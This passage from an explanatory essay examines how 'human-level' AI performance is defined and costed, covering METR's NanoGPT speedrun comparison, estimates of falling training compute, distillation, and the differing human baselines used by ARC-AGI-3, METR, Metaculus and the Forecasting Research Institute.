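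METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, METR worked out that people put in about 16 hours for each 1% increase in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then ran six AI models on the same problem with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best two models sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%.

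The best models matched people on small budgets but fell behind on large ones. METR calls the human cost very uncertain. A fall in wages to $75 an hour would halve that cost and make every agent look worse by comparison, even though the agents' abilities would be unchanged.

The comparison also depends on how the human cost is measured. ARC Prize paid the people who tested its games about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The electricity to power a 20-watt brain would cost only 0.067 cents per game. An AI system that cost a dollar per game would be 13 times cheaper than a person by the first measure and about 1,500 times more expensive by the second.

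### How fast the requirement falls

The compute needed to reach a given score also falls over time as researchers find better algorithms and training data. Estimates of how fast it falls differ widely, partly because researchers hold different things fixed when they measure it.

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. The training compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which is about a threefold fall each year. That matches the rate Crox used to correct Cotra's forecast. In December 2025, Epoch AI put the fall at about sixfold a year, with wide uncertainty. The same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that it was 16- to 60-fold a year.

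These rates diverge quickly. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training to reach some score today:

| Yearly fall in training compute | Needed for the same score three years later |
|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6-fold (Epoch AI) | 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16-fold (Scher's low figure) | 2 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60-fold (Scher's high figure) | 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP |

The first and last rows are a factor of 8,000 apart.

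Some of the disagreement is about facts, since AI companies rarely publish their training compute and outsiders have to estimate it, and the rest is about what to count. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, which is called *distillation*. The small model may then reach the large one's old score with very little training compute of its own, but only because the large one had already been trained. An estimate that leaves out the large model's compute is right for a company that can copy its rivals, but too low for predicting how much compute it will take to reach a score for the first time. Developers can also train for a popular test, which makes the compute needed for that score fall faster than the compute needed for the ability the test was meant to measure.

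Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of running a model at a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper chips and competition between sellers. After trying to remove both effects, they estimated that better algorithms reduced the price about threefold a year. This is similar to Ho and colleagues' figure, but theirs is for training a model rather than running one, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

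A compute requirement for human-level performance therefore needs a date, or at least a statement of which algorithms are available.

### Which person?

"Human level" also depends on the human. Tests and forecasting surveys have used very different people:

| Test or forecast | Human standard |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | The median number of actions among members of the public who completed a level |
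| METR's time horizon | Skilled professionals with about five years' experience, new to the task |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Several tests, including the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Several harder tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to identify the machine |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |

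ARC Prize recruited about 500 people without selecting for skill at puzzles. Astra, using the adapter, needed fewer actions than their median on 96% of levels. That median excludes everyone who gave up on the level, so the median player is somewhat better than a typical member of the public.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR's human baseline rests on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR reports that most of the people it hired had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest and relied on estimates for the others. If specialists are ten times faster than METR's contractors, timing specialists would cut the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 from nearly five hours to about half an hour. That is almost as large a change as raising the required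 success rate from 50% to 80%.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts. In July 2026, its forecasters expected weakly general AI in August 2028 and the first general system in October 2032. The second definition also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, which has little to do with whether an AI system could do office work. Many of the same people made both forecasts, so the four-year gap probably comes mostly from the difference in definitions.

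The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, assuming such a system arrives before 2100. The panel differs from Metaculus's users in many ways, so its definition can't explain the whole difference between the two forecasts. But the definition is very demanding. No person is better than nine in ten lawyers, nine in ten accountants and nine in ten software engineers, and a system that beat most professionals in all but one of these jobs would still not meet it.

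Using the best person in the world as the standard would be stricter still, and how good that person is depends on how many people have tried the task. If ability at a task is normally distributed, the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. The human level would therefore rise as a task became more popular, even if human brains stayed the same.

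Some of these standards can be ranked. A system that beats the 90th-percentile lawyer at a legal task also beats the median lawyer at it, so the minimum compute for the first standard is at least as high as for the second. Metaculus's and the Forecasting Research Institute's standards for a general system can't be ranked in this way, because a system could build the model car that Metaculus requires but fail to practise law as the Forecasting Research Institute requires, or the reverse.
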